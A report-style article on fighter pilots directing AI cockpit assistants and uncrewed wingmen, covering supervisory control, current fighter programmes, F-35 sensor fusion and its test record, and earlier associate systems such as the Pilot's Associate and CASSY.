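# The fighter pilot as mission commander of AI assistants and uncrewed wingmen

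## The fighter pilot's job and the aircraft now being built

In crewed-uncrewed teaming, crewed and uncrewed aircraft fly one mission under a human commander. Older documents use the term manned-unmanned teaming, or MUM-T. In the fighter version, a pilot in a combat jet directs one or more uncrewed wingmen, which scout ahead, jam radars, carry extra missiles or draw fire away from the jet. European programmes call these aircraft remote carriers, and the US Air Force calls them collaborative combat aircraft, or CCAs.

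Air forces want uncrewed wingmen because they should cost less than crewed fighters and because commanders can send them where it would be too dangerous to send a person. Under current plans, the person directing them will also be flying a fighter. Designers of the next combat aircraft therefore intend to have software do more of the flying and most of the sensor work, so that the pilot has time to direct the mission.

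### What a fighter pilot does

Student pilots learn to prioritise their tasks in the order "aviate, navigate, communicate". They first keep the aircraft flying, then keep it heading to the right place, and talk only when both are under control. In combat, pilots must also run sensors and defences, and their highest-level task is making tactical decisions.

Flying has become the easiest of the five tasks to automate. In a fly-by-wire jet such as the Eurofighter, the stick sends the pilot's request to a computer, which moves the control surfaces and keeps the aircraft inside its limits, so the pilot can pull hard without stalling or breaking it. Navigation covers the route, timing over the target, airspace boundaries, known missile sites and, always, the fuel needed to get home. Pilots communicate over a radio shared with the rest of the formation and a controller on the ground or in a radar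 aircraft, and through a data link, which passes positions and targets between aircraft without speech.

Sensors and defences take up more of a pilot's attention than outsiders tend to expect. In an older fighter, the pilot points the radar by hand, choosing how high, how wide and how far it searches, while listening for tones from a warning receiver that detects other radars. In the F-35, sensor fusion software does much of this work by combining measurements from several sensors into one estimate of what each object is and where. The pilot still decides whether a contact is hostile, whether to attack or turn away, which missile to use and when, and whether the mission remains worth the risk.

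The pilot has to do all of this at once and quickly. Two jets flying towards each other at 300 metres a second, about the speed of sound at high altitude, close 36 kilometres every minute. A pilot who first detects the opponent at 90 kilometres has two and a half minutes before they pass, and much less before one of them is in range of the other's missiles. In that time the pilot has to identify the contact, check that the rules allow an attack, agree with the rest of the formation on who takes which target, climb and accelerate to give the missile more range, fire, and turn away far enough to be safe while keeping the target on radar. The pilot would also have to keep track of each uncrewed wingman's position, fuel, weapons and orders.

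### Flight lead, wingman, mission commander

Fighters seldom fly alone. The basic unit is a pair, and two pairs make a flight of four. The flight lead plans the sortie, briefs it and makes the tactical decisions in the air. A wingman holds position, searches an agreed part of the sky, attacks the targets the lead assigns, and reports. Human wingmen can also contribute beyond their orders, because they heard the briefing, know what the lead is trying to achieve, and can speak up when the lead has missed something.

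The mission commander oversees the flight leads and is responsible for a whole package of aircraft, sometimes dozens of fighters, jammers and tankers, often from several units. The commander is usually an experienced flight lead who does the job from the cockpit while also leading a flight. In US Air Force squadrons, pilots work up to the role over years, starting as wingmen, then leading two aircraft and later four before commanding a package.

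In the debate on future fighters, the term more broadly means the person who sets the aims, tasks and limits of a group of aircraft during a mission, however small the group, and answers for the result. Designers want every pilot to do the part of this job that happens in the air, which means dividing the work among the aircraft, limiting what each may do, watching progress and changing the orders when the situation changes. A few experienced pilots would still plan large packages and coordinate them with other units. The change would still be large for junior pilots, who now spend their first tour following a lead but would instead give orders to machines from the start.

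Industry describes the aircraft in much the same terms. *Edgewing opens first GCAP engineering site in Turin* (West, 2026) reports that the company designing the British-Italian-Japanese fighter wants it to offer artificial intelligence support for pilots and to direct drones and other assets as a "flying team captain". That phrase makes the aircraft the captain, but this report defines command as a person's role, and much of the difficulty is keeping a person in command while software does more of the work.

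### Control, workload and awareness

Engineers call the arrangement that designers have in mind supervisory control. A person sets goals, machines repeatedly measure the result, compare it with the goal and correct the difference, and the person monitors them and steps in when needed. For example, a pilot on patrol enters a height, a speed and a circuit to fly, and the autopilot makes the hundreds of small corrections needed to follow them. Thomas Sheridan, the American engineer who did most to shape the idea, divided the supervisor's role into planning the task, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the outcome for next time. None of these is steering, and an observer can't see most of them, so it is easy to underestimate how much effort they take.

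That effort is called workload, the share of a person's limited mental capacity that current tasks use. It differs from the number or difficulty of the tasks. A new pilot refuelling from a tanker at night, in cloud, may have no capacity left to answer a simple radio call, while a veteran behind the same tanker answers it and asks about the weather at base. Tasks also interfere more with each other when they need the same eyes, ears or hands, so a spoken message from an assistant may take little effort to follow in a quiet minute and much more when the controller is talking.

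Situation awareness is distinct from workload. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined it in 1995 as having three levels: perceiving what is around, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. Suppose a new symbol appears on the warning display. Noticing it is the first level, recognising it as the tracking radar of a missile battery is the second, and working out that the aircraft will enter the battery's range in 40 seconds on its present course is the third. Automation that takes over a task reduces workload, but it can also remove the activity that kept the pilot aware of events. Lower workload alone therefore does not show that a design is good, because a comfortable pilot who no longer knows what is going on is a worse commander than a busy one who does.

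Automation is a matter of degree. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-step scale that later work still uses. The person does everything at the lowest step. The computer proposes an action at the fifth step and carries it out if the person approves. It goes ahead at the sixth unless the person vetoes it within a set time, and at the tenth it acts without any human involvement. Pilots can move along such a scale in flight when they use the system that releases chaff and flares, the decoys against radar-guided and heat-seeking missiles. On many Western fighters, this system has a manual mode, in which the pilot picks a release pattern and presses the switch. In semi-automatic mode, the software picks the pattern and waits for the pilot's consent. In automatic mode, it releases the decoys without waiting for consent each time.

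A single number cannot fully describe a system's automation, however, because automation can be high at one stage of a task and low at another. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens made this point in 2000, distinguishing between gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The semi-automatic dispenser does the first three by itself and stops at the fourth. So "a highly automated cockpit" means little unless the speaker specifies the function and stage. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, went further in 2012 and recommended that levels no longer be used to define autonomy, because they direct attention to the machine rather than to how people and machines share the work. Levels remain useful as shorthand for a single function.

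### Three kinds of software

Reports on "AI in the cockpit" often run together three kinds of software that do different jobs.

A cockpit assistant runs on board the crewed aircraft. It interprets the situation and advises the pilot, or acts for the pilot within agreed limits. When a missile battery appears on the planned route, an assistant might plot a route round it and show how much extra fuel the detour would use. The pilot can reject bad advice if they recognise it as bad.

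Tactical autonomy software on the uncrewed wingman turns an order, such as to search an area while staying out of a certain radar's range, into flight paths, sensor use and manoeuvres. Because an enemy will try to jam the data link, the software has to keep the aircraft useful, or at least harmless, when the pilot cannot reach it. The US Air Force buys this software separately from the aircraft. It bought its first wingmen from two manufacturers and gave autonomy software contracts to six vendors (Smith, 2026, *GA-ASI, Anduril Win Air Force CCA Production Contracts*). It plans to choose a primary software provider by summer 2027.

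The third kind flies the fighter itself. In 2025 Saab and the German software company Helsing let Helsing's Centaur agent manoeuvre a Gripen E fighter through long-range engagements with a pilot on board. The agent also cued the pilot when to fire, which is an assistant's job, so one product can fill both roles. The two roles still need different trials. Outflying a human in a dogfight shows that software can control an aircraft well, but not that it can work out what a pilot is trying to do or present advice that a pilot can check in two seconds.

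### Who is building what in December 2026

The Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), the joint fighter of Britain, Italy and Japan, is the furthest along in Europe. In July 2026 the three governments gave an 18-month development contract to Edgewing, the consortium of BAE Systems, Leonardo and Japan Aircraft Industrial Enhancement (Kington, 2026, *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet*). The contract covers the rest of the concept and assessment phase and further detailed design, so much about the cockpit is presumably still undecided. Delivery is due in 2035. Later that month Canada became an observer, the first country to join the three founders in any form (Young, Hepher and Plucinska, 2026, *New British prime minister gains early defense win with Canada fighter jet*). In October Edgewing opened an engineering site in Turin, with British and Japanese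 sites to follow.

In June 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron dropped the joint fighter planned under the Future Combat Air System (FCAS). France and Germany had launched the program in 2017, and Spain joined them. It was to include a crewed fighter, supporting drones, and a "combat cloud", the secure network linking them all. Rinke (2026), in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, reported that the remaining parts, including the combat cloud, would probably keep the FCAS name. Space War's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* quotes a German official who described the part that is to continue as a "nervous system" for aircraft and drones. It is unclear how firm the plan to continue is. The existing FCAS contracts run out this year, as Sprenger (2026) noted in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*.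 The strongest public commitment since June has come from a general, French air force chief Jérôme Bellanger, who told parliament in October that France must "absolutely continue" work on the cloud with Germany and others.

France now plans to build its next fighter, the Avion de Combat du Futur, as a national project. Bellanger wants it flying conventional missions in 2040. *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse* (Ruitenberg, 2026) attributes that date to the need to carry a new nuclear missile in 2050. *Successeur du Rafale* (Lausson, 2026) reports that the prototype phase is to start in 2027 and development of the production aircraft in 2029.

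Germany has not decided whether to join GCAP or back a new project that Airbus would develop with European partners for the early 2040s. Boris Pistorius, the defence minister, expects a decision by the end of March 2027, as dpa-AFX (2026) reported in *Pistorius*. Linnemann (2026), in *Kampfjet-Nachfolge*, relayed a press report that Italy's defence minister would offer Germany only observer status in GCAP, which would give it no say in the design. The Italian government denied this and called observer status a first step to full membership. Merz has also publicly asked whether a next-generation crewed fighter still makes sense for the German air force. If Germany decided against one, there would be no cockpit for an AI assistant, and someone elsewhere would have to command the drones.

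The US Air Force moved from prototypes to orders in June 2026, when it cleared two uncrewed wingmen for production, the FQ-42 from General Atomics and the FQ-44 from Anduril (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). It wants roughly 1,000 CCA in all, according to Smith, and has chosen the F-22, a 1990s fighter, as the first to work with them. France is taking a similar route on a smaller scale, and its air force will test an uncrewed wingman with a Rafale in 2028, according to Aviation Week's *France Broadens CCA Ambitions With 2028 Rafale Trial*. The first pilots to command uncrewed wingmen will therefore probably do so years before GCAP arrives, in older cockpits designed for pilots with human wingmen.

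## The pilot as information manager: sensor fusion in the F-35

The F-35 is the closest working precedent for the cockpits that GCAP and its rivals are planning, because its fusion software has already taken over most of the sensor work. The US services had received 812 F-35s by September 2025, so the idea has a long record, and official testers have documented many of its faults.

### One display for each sensor

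No single sensor gives a pilot all the necessary information about another aircraft. A radar measures distance well but covers only the sector ahead. An infrared sensor detects heat and measures direction accurately but distance poorly. A radar warning receiver misses any opponent whose radar is off. In older fighters, each sensor had its own display and controls, and the pilot had to judge whether a radar return, a heat source and a warning tone came from the same aircraft.

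*F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification* (Lemons, Carrington and colleagues, 2018), by four Lockheed Martin engineers, is the most detailed public account of the F-35's electronics. It describes how pilots of earlier fighters spent "precious minutes" setting up radar scans and adjusting tilt, gain and refresh rate, while watching several displays to run an intercept. In two-seat fighters, the second crew member did much of this work. An F-15E back-seater told Skaff (2013), the engineer responsible for the F-35's pilot interface, that he scanned separate displays for radar, electronic warfare and data link, built a mental picture from them and described it to the pilot. In a flight of four, the four back-seaters then compared their pictures by voice. Doing this well took hundreds of hours of practice.

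Later fighters put the readings on one screen, so the pilot no longer had to look around for them, but the screen was still cluttered because three sensors could draw three symbols for one aircraft. Skaff recalls flying an F-16 against fighters that had just received a data link, which added every track's speed and height to the radar display. Their pilots stared at the screen and forgot the fight outside the canopy. The F-16 pilots joked afterwards that their opponents had "died with more SA [situation awareness] than anyone". In Endsley's terms, those pilots had plenty of information to perceive but too little time to understand it.

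### From measurement to track

Fusion software keeps a list of tracks, each a running estimate of one object's position, movement and identity. It builds these tracks from sensor measurements. Thomas Frey, then Lockheed Martin's chief scientist for fusion, gave an example at a conference (Aviation Today, 2018). With 35 aircraft nearby, the infrared sensors might detect all 35 but give only their directions, while the electronic warfare receivers might pick up 22 and the radar might have six in view.

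When a measurement arrives, the software must determine whether it belongs to an existing track or a new object, a step called association. The software then updates the track's position and velocity, and the covariance, an estimate of how accurate those figures are. It also updates the object's identity, which includes whether it is friend or foe, its class and the type of aircraft, each with a level of confidence. Pilots can program a rule for how much evidence they require before declaring a target's identity, and the software checks each track against it. The main display shows foes as red diamonds, friends as green circles and suspects as yellow squares.

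Lemons and colleagues describe how the software ranks the tracks about once a second and checks whether each is accurate and complete enough. It reports any shortfall to a scheduler, which picks a sensor and a mode to fill the gap while leaving time to search for new objects. For instance, if the infrared sensor has an accurate direction but no distance, the scheduler points the radar in the same direction. When an aircraft leaves the radar's field of view, the infrared cameras around the fuselage can keep tracking it, according to SLDinfo's *The F-35 and Advanced Sensor Fusion* (2012). The pilot can ask for particular information but does not have to manage this process.

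F-35s also exchange data over their own link, the Multifunction Advanced Data Link (MADL). The software can triangulate a target's position by combining bearings from jets in different places. Frey said that each jet transmits only what its own sensors have measured, not the fused picture that includes other aircraft's reports, which he called "rumors". This rule prevents the software from counting the same measurement more than once. Suppose one jet measures a bearing with an error of 1 degree and three others send it back as their own. Software that treated the four reports as independent would calculate an error of half a degree, even though only one measurement had been taken.

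### A worked example

The standard way to combine two independent measurements is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its error. Suppose a radar puts an aircraft at a bearing of 30.0 degrees with an error of 1.0, and an infrared sensor puts it at 30.8 degrees with an error of 0.2. These figures are illustrative and are not the F-35's. The weights are 1/1.0² = 1 and 1/0.2² = 25, so:

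- combined bearing = (1 × 30.0 + 25 × 30.8) / 26 = 30.77 degrees
- combined error = 1/√26 = 0.196, or about 0.2 degrees

The radar barely changes the bearing estimate, but it adds the distance that the infrared sensor lacks. At 60 kilometres, the sideways error falls from about a kilometre with the radar alone to about 200 metres with both sensors.

Now suppose the two sensors detected different aircraft. The radar return came from one at 30.0 degrees and 60 kilometres, and the heat came from another at 30.8 degrees and 90 kilometres. If the software associates the two readings, it produces the same track as before, at 30.77 degrees and 60 kilometres, with the same stated error of 200 metres. There is no aircraft at that point. The nearer one is 800 metres to the side, four times the stated error, and the farther one is 30 kilometres beyond and missing from the display.

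The formula for the combined error uses only the two sensors' errors, not their readings, so a small combined error is no evidence that the readings belong together. The system has to catch the mistake during association, but the bearings here provide little evidence of it. Two readings of a single aircraft would typically differ by √(1.0² + 0.2²), or about 1 degree, and these differ by only 0.8. A stricter test that rejected any pair more than half a degree apart would separate the two aircraft, but it would also split a single aircraft into two tracks about six times in ten, assuming normally distributed errors. Designers therefore have to balance the risk of merging tracks against the risk of splitting them.

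More measurements make the trade-off easier. A radar look along the 30.8-degree line, for instance, could reveal the second aircraft. But the F-35's scheduler looks for tracks that fall short of the required accuracy, and this one would already appear accurate. A mistaken merger could therefore last until the two aircraft were far enough apart for new readings to conflict.

### What official testers found

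The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports on the F-35 each year, independently of the programme that builds it. DOT&E's fiscal 2015 report, *F-35 JSF*, found that faults in fusion, electronic warfare and weapons employment gave pilots ambiguous displays of threats. Testers flew a corrected version of the software 17 times in March 2015. It performed somewhat better but still had trouble distinguishing ground targets from clutter, so the programme fielded the earlier version and postponed the corrections. The Marine Corps declared its first F-35s ready for operations that July.

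A year later fusion was "still unacceptable", according to DOT&E's *F-35 JSF* for fiscal 2016. When all the sensors contributed, one aircraft often appeared as two tracks or with several false tracks. A single enemy radar on the ground could also produce several false tracks. Pilots could not bring back tracks that had timed out, which matters because missile batteries switch their radars on only briefly. MADL made things worse by passing erroneous tracks to the rest of the formation. Transmitting only first-hand data stops jets from repeating one another's data, but it does not help when a jet's own sensors and software have produced the error.

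According to DOT&E, test crews had coped with the split tracks during early developmental testing by switching off some sensors. DOT&E called this workaround unacceptable for combat because it defeats the purpose of fusion. The Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, emphasized the workaround in *F-35 Continues to Stumble* but described it as something pilots were still doing. Both accounts treated the split tracks as a current fault.

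Lemons and colleagues write that Lockheed Martin tried to reduce display clutter in the last few software versions of the original development programme, which ended in April 2018. They give no figures for how many duplicate tracks remained. They cite a 20-to-1 kill ratio in the 2017 Red Flag exercise, but that ratio also reflects stealth, tactics and the help of other aircraft. Frey's statement that pilots had successfully fired missiles at targets using only shared data is more direct evidence that fusion could work well, at least under test conditions.

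It is not publicly known whether the faults of 2016 remain. DOT&E (2024) assessed later software, but most of its findings on combat effectiveness are redacted in the released version. The readable text states that new versions often disrupted functions that had worked before. The latest annual chapter, DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, published in March 2026, does not mention split or false tracks. This is weak evidence that they have been fixed, because the testers had been unable to assess the newest software version properly. The programme had planned three iterations of that version and needed at least thirteen. During fiscal 2025 testers filed 17 deficiency reports against it, many about functions that had worked in earlier versions.

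The same chapter describes pilots having to reset the mission systems in flight. Nobody knows how often this happens, since the maintenance database does not log resets automatically and pilots tend not to report them. A picture that disappears during a reset may be as dangerous for a pilot as one with a false track. As of September 2025, the US services had received no combat-capable aircraft with the newest computers, known as Technology Refresh 3.

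### What pilots say

Pilots' opinions of the change vary with the version they flew and with who was asking. In *Outsight In*, on manufacturer Lockheed Martin's programme site, US Air Force Major Christopher Jeffers says that the aircraft "knows what you want" and increases awareness of the battlespace. Lieutenant Colonel Berke, a Marine pilot who had flown the F-16, F-18, F-22 and F-35, called the cockpit's designer "a genius" in a 2012 interview that Skaff's publisher quotes.

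Pilots who spoke to testers were more critical. DOT&E's fiscal 2016 report records complaints that the main tactical display, where fusion results appear, reduced awareness and added to workload. POGO quotes test pilots who found the helmet display "operationally unusable and potentially unsafe" because symbols hid ground targets. None of these accounts includes workload measurements, and the favourable ones come from sources that promote the aircraft. But all of them describe F-35 pilots spending less time operating the sensors and more time interpreting a fused picture, which can ease or add to their work depending on how good the picture is.

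Fusion also changes what a flight lead needs to say. Skaff points out that leads once had to describe the battle over the radio so their wingmen could picture it. In the F-35, a new pilot sees the same picture as a lead with 1,000 hours in the jet, though Skaff concedes that the two will read it differently. That difference matters for plans to have junior pilots direct uncrewed wingmen, because a shared display cannot give them the experience to judge what the aircraft it shows will do next.

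### How far the precedent goes

F-35 fusion determines what the pilot sees but leaves the choice of manoeuvres and shots to the pilot. It does not recommend an attack or a retreat, or command other aircraft. The identification rule comes closest to advice, since it shows when a target meets the conditions that the pilot set. The aircraft also announces missile launches and their direction aloud. The software points sensors on its own, and a radar transmission can give away the jet's position.

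An AI assistant would depend on the same tracks. If one enemy fighter appeared as two, the assistant might propose sending an uncrewed wingman after each. If two enemies appeared as one, it might leave the second out of its plan, and the pilot would see nothing on the display to prompt a question. An assistant should therefore show how confident it is in the tracks behind its advice and let the pilot look at the underlying sensor readings. The F-35 already has a control that lets only one sensor's track through. Engineers added it so that test pilots could check individual sensors, according to SLDinfo, but it could also help a pilot who doubts the fused result.

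Adding uncrewed wingmen would make fusion harder. Mitchell and Schuck (2024) point out in *An Open Architecture for Data Fusion* that every practical fusion engine needs tuning to its application, and a remote carrier with a new sensor changes the application. MADL mostly connects F-35s, which run the same software, but Europe's combat cloud would have to connect aircraft from several manufacturers. The F-35's engineers met a mild form of this problem with Link 16, the older data link that most Western fighters use. The receiving aircraft's software could mishandle a message even when it met the standard.

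Machine learning is also entering fusion. Trimble reports in *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI-Trained Fix For F-35 Combat ID* that an F-35 used an AI model to resolve a confusing identification problem in real time during Project Overwatch, a company-led flight demonstration. This is still fusion, because the model helps label an object and the pilot still decides how to respond.

The F-35's record is less useful for predicting whether an AI assistant will give good advice. Testers can check the tracks that fusion produces against the recorded positions of real aircraft and count the false ones. They have no such record for judging a recommendation to turn back, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the pilot had chosen differently, and experienced pilots may disagree about the right answer. Good advice also depends on what the pilot is trying to achieve. Fusion can work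 with crude priorities, such as giving nearby targets more sensor time, but an assistant that plans a detour must account for whether the pilot would rather save fuel or arrive on time.

Only some of the time that fusion saves is available for commanding wingmen. Lockheed Martin's stated aim was to return the pilot to "the role of tactician", so F-35 pilots already spend saved time on tactics. Directing uncrewed aircraft would compete with that work, and having to keep checking for false tracks would leave the pilot even less time.

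## The cockpit associate: programmes from 1986 to 2000

Software that advises a pilot needs a much fuller representation of the pilot's aims than sensor fusion does. From the mid-1980s, the United States, Germany and France paid for cockpit software meant to follow the mission plan and the pilot's actions, infer the pilot's current goal, and suggest or carry out whatever served that goal. American engineers called such software an associate system.

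### What counts as an associate

*User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) gives three criteria for an associate. It performs roughly the same range of activities as a human expert in the job. It takes the initiative when necessary but generally follows its human colleague's lead. It also coordinates its simultaneous activities so that its overall behaviour stays appropriate. A software version of the F-15E's back-seater would meet all three criteria, and some engineers of the period talked of a "black box back seater".

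Most cockpit automation falls well short of this standard. An autopilot holds the height the pilot selects, even if the aircraft is heading for a hillside, and covers no other part of the mission. A radar warning receiver acts unprompted, but it sounds the same tone whether the pilot is fleeing a missile battery or has come to attack it. A route planner can be far more sophisticated than either, but it still does only one job and has no record of why the pilot wants the route. Miller calls capable single-function tools of this kind "assistants", a narrower sense than the usual one.

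The name "associate" also implies a rank. In a paper in Taylor and Reising's collection *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1995), the Honeywell engineers Christopher Miller and Victor Riley called the associate "subordinate but semi-autonomous". Miller and Dorneich recall in *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (2006) that designers chose the word over "drone", "assistant" and "coach" because they wanted a machine competent enough to interrupt the pilot when necessary, but always serving the pilot's goals.

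### The Pilot's Associate

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had funded computing research since the 1960s, and in the early 1980s its director needed to show Washington how that research would benefit the armed forces. The Pilot's Associate was one of three applications in his pitch, according to a history published by the Good Science Project. It was meant to help a fighter pilot with every decision that sensors and computers could reasonably support, including changes to the mission plan in flight.

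Work began in 1986 under two parallel contracts. Lockheed built a version for air combat and McDonnell one for ground attack. Miller and Dorneich put each contract at about $40 million, while the Good Science Project gives DARPA's awards as $13.2 million to Lockheed and $8.8 million to McDonnell. The companies' own money may explain part of the difference, since each agreed to pay half the development cost, hoping for an advantage in the competition that later produced the F-22.

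Banks and Lizza, who ran the project for the Air Force, describe five cooperating subsystems in *Pilot's Associate* (1991). One assessed the tactical situation and another the state of the aircraft. A third planned the mission, a fourth planned tactics, and the fifth handled communication with the pilot. Each was an expert system, in which programmers had written specialists' knowledge as rules, often in the form "if this, then that".

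Each expert system had its own objective, so the pilot sometimes received conflicting advice. For instance, the tactics planner might advise a hard turn away from a missile, which would burn a lot of fuel, while the mission planner advised saving fuel for the flight home. Lockheed's remedy was the plan-and-goal graph, a data structure that links each goal to the plans that could achieve it. The software could infer the pilot's goal by matching the pilot's actions to this graph, and fit its advice to that goal.

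In March 1988 Lockheed's version ran through a simulated mission. It dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned when the situation changed, recommended evasive action and released flares. It took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of computing, but this caused little concern because the planners had counted on faster computers, which later arrived. A second demonstration in November 1989 added reasoning with imperfect sensor data. By 1991 both teams had completed a simulated full mission.

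After the 1988 demonstration, the Air Force hoped to have a system ready for its aircraft within three years, but it never got one. According to the Good Science Project's history, the software could not recognise certain manoeuvres or accurately predict the resulting geometry. Advice on evading an opponent is of little use without a prediction of where the opponent will be in ten seconds. The same history quotes Banks and Lizza on the lack of methods for reasoning under uncertainty, modelling the pilot, and verifying software built on expert knowledge. The lack of verification methods might have kept the system out of service even if its advice had been good.

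Miller and Dorneich also say that associate technology was going into the F-22, citing a contractor's web page. This is a weaker claim than saying the F-22 has an associate, because it would be true even if the aircraft used only one module or algorithm.

### The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate

The US Army adopted the idea for a two-pilot attack and scout helicopter. Its Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate programme cost about $80 million, and the main contractor was McDonnell Douglas, which soon merged with Boeing. The associate software ran on top of a package of new sensors, radios and targeting equipment that could also work without it.

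The central component was a task network, which modelled every task the crew could perform in the aircraft and the alternative ways of doing each. Before take-off, it held that day's mission plan. In flight, the crew's actions and outside events switched tasks on and off, so the network kept a running list of completed, active and expected tasks.

A second component, the intent estimator, compared the crew's behaviour with stored templates of plans. If the crew had departed from the mission plan, the estimator could replace the tasks in the network with ones that matched their actions. This mattered most when the sensors had missed something. No sensor on the helicopter could detect rifle fire, but the software could infer it when the pilot suddenly weaved, swung the weapons round and started talking on the radio.

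A third component, the Cockpit Information Manager, arranged the displays. Whenever the list of active tasks changed, it assigned each task to a combination of pilot, copilot and software that the crew had approved beforehand. It ranked the information each person would need and assigned it to screens, symbols and sounds. Then it estimated the workload and scored the layout, with penalties for missing information and for changes that would surprise a pilot. If time allowed, it looked for a better layout before changing anything.

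Miller follows the system through two minutes of a reconnaissance mission. The helicopter is flying into enemy territory, with the map showing a wide area and the planned route, when an unexpected threat appears. The network switches on a task called "actions on contact", which here means manoeuvring to avoid detection, scanning the area and sending a report. The screens change to a sensor page, a map and a flight page. The map zooms in to show the terrain in detail, and threat symbols replace the route markings. Depending on what the pilots have authorised, the copilot writes the report, the software writes it for the copilot's approval, or the software handles it alone.

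The crew then decides to fight. The intent estimator infers this from their behaviour and switches on the attack task, which runs from choosing a firing position to assessing the damage. A weapons page replaces the copilot's flight page. The software recommends a firing position in a pop-up window and shows the position's scores on nine criteria. It places the window where it covers the least important symbols. When the crew turns for home, the navigation symbols return.

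These changes saved the crew a lot of button-pressing, as long as the software had correctly inferred what they were doing. Each pilot therefore had four small lighted buttons that showed the inferred phase of the mission, the top task of each pilot and the top task of the associate. Pilots could press a button to correct a mistake. Earlier associates offered no such direct way to see and change the inference.

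### What the helicopter pilots accepted

In February and March 1998, eight pilots in four crews tested the system in a Boeing simulator, after about 11 hours of simulator training and 14 hours in the classroom. Each crew flew 14 short scenarios and four full missions of an hour or more, half of them with the associate and half with only the new equipment. This design separated the effect of the associate from that of better sensors. However, the team lacked the time and money to include task allocation, and intent estimation worked only for actions on contact.

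The pilots rated the display behaviours from 1 to 5, and the team had set an average of 3.5 as the pass mark. Three of the four passed. Pilots reported correcting the choice of symbols least often. The planned repairs show that they were less satisfied with the pop-up windows, which the team wanted to position more accurately and predictably, and with the map, which needed finer control of position and zoom. No pilot rejected any behaviour outright, and none of the eight switched any off during the full missions, although they could have.

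Pilots gave the system's intent estimation mixed ratings. They reported that it frequently recognised a contact when it should have (an average rating of 4.15), but occasionally declared one when they meant to carry on past the threat (2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then"). The team planned to make the software better at telling a chance encounter from a crew's deliberate attack on the enemy. Most pilots liked the four buttons, which scored between 4.0 and 4.4. Miller suggests that the buttons and the system's predictability made pilots more willing to tolerate its mistakes.

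Workload fell from 57 points to 46 on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, time pressure, effort and other aspects of a task. The drop was statistically significant. Pilots also rated themselves about half a point more effective, on a five-point scale, at the main mission tasks, but their answers to the index's own question about performance did not differ significantly. Miller attributes the lack of difference to pilots judging themselves against what they thought possible with the cockpit they had.

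These are the opinions of eight people who knew which version they were flying, and the team had not finished analysing the recorded performance data when the paper appeared. The results support the claim that trained crews will accept an associate that is sometimes wrong, but they are weaker evidence that crews fight better with one.

The system first flew in October 1998, in a modified Apache Longbow. By the following July, when Boeing showed it to the press, it had flown more than 90 hours but still needed more tests before the Army could field it (Boeing, 1999). In a second release that October, Boeing reported more than 91 sorties in two months of trials in Arizona (Boeing, 1999). Neither release includes any measure of how the crews performed. The flights show that the software could run on board a real helicopter, which the Pilot's Associate had never done in a fighter. Boeing and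 the Army later used the technology in several projects, including one in which helicopters worked with drones.

### Error or intent: CASSY and CAMA

In Germany, Reiner Onken's group at the armed forces university in Munich started from pilot error. Onken argued that conventional automation could make errors more likely, because it calculated from whatever assumptions the crew had entered and had no means of checking them against the situation. He set two requirements for a better system:

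1. It must present the full flight situation and guide the crew's attention to the objectively most urgent task.
2. If the crew is still overloaded, it must turn the situation into one that they can handle normally.

The system should direct the crew's attention before it takes over any of their work. If air traffic control changes the runway while a crew is busy avoiding bad weather, the system should first make sure they have noticed the change and will deal with it next. It should plan the new approach for them only if they can't keep up. *The Cockpit Assistant Systems CASSY/CAMA* (Onken, 1999) argued that engineers could now turn such requirements into clear specifications. That is easier for airline flying than for combat, because published airline procedures largely settle what is most urgent.

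CASSY, the Cockpit Assistant System, was for civil flying. Its most original part distinguished pilots' mistakes from deliberate departures from the flight plan. The software derived the expected heading, height, speed and system settings from the plan, with a tolerance for each, and adjusted them to the individual pilot's habits. When the aircraft went outside a tolerance, the software compared the crew's behaviour with a stored list of possible intentions, such as breaking off a landing or flying round a thunderstorm. If one fitted, it treated the departure as deliberate and revised the flight plan. Otherwise it treated the departure as an error and gave a hint or a warning.

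In an invented example, the plan calls for a heading of 090 degrees, give or take 5, and the aircraft turns to 120. If there is a storm ahead, the turn is consistent with avoiding it, and the software plans a new route from the far side of the storm. If the sky is clear, the software points out the wrong heading.

The method gives a needless warning when a pilot acts for a good reason that is not on the list. It also misses any mistake that happens to look like one of the stored intentions, and the software then builds a new plan around that mistake. The second failure is more dangerous because everything on the display is then consistent with the mistake.

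In June 1994 the group tested CASSY for 11 hours on a research aircraft that flew from Braunschweig to Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hanover in ordinary air traffic. Gerlach and Onken report in Taylor and Reising's collection that the system detected pilot errors, including deliberate ones, and that wrong warnings were infrequent and never critical. The system also picked up controllers' instructions as the pilot read them back and fitted them into the flight plan.

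CAMA, the Crew Assistant Military Aircraft, applied the same approach to military transports. *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions* (Lenz and Onken, 2000) describes it as a "cognitive loop" with four steps. The software monitors the situation, including the crew's actions, and diagnoses how it differs from what the mission's goals require. It then plans a response and acts, mostly by making a proposal to the crew. The crew's next actions become new input, so a pilot can turn down a proposal by flying differently. In hostile areas, CAMA could calculate a low-level route in a few seconds, using terrain to hide from known missile sites.

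Ten German air force transport pilots tried CAMA in a simulator in November 1997 and May 1998. Each flew a full mission three times, with a low-level leg past missile sites, a drop, and changes of route and destination on the way. They rated the system from 1 (best) to 7 on questions including whether they always understood its actions and whether it made them aware of their own faults. Lenz and Onken report that the pilots thought CAMA increased flight safety, mission efficiency and the chance of survival. Their paper describes no comparison runs without CAMA, so the ratings show that the pilots liked it and expected it to help, but not how much it helped.

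In March 2000 the group flew CAMA on ATTAS, the German aerospace centre's research aircraft, with air force transport pilots at the controls. The flights included low-level sections, and the group planned more for that November.

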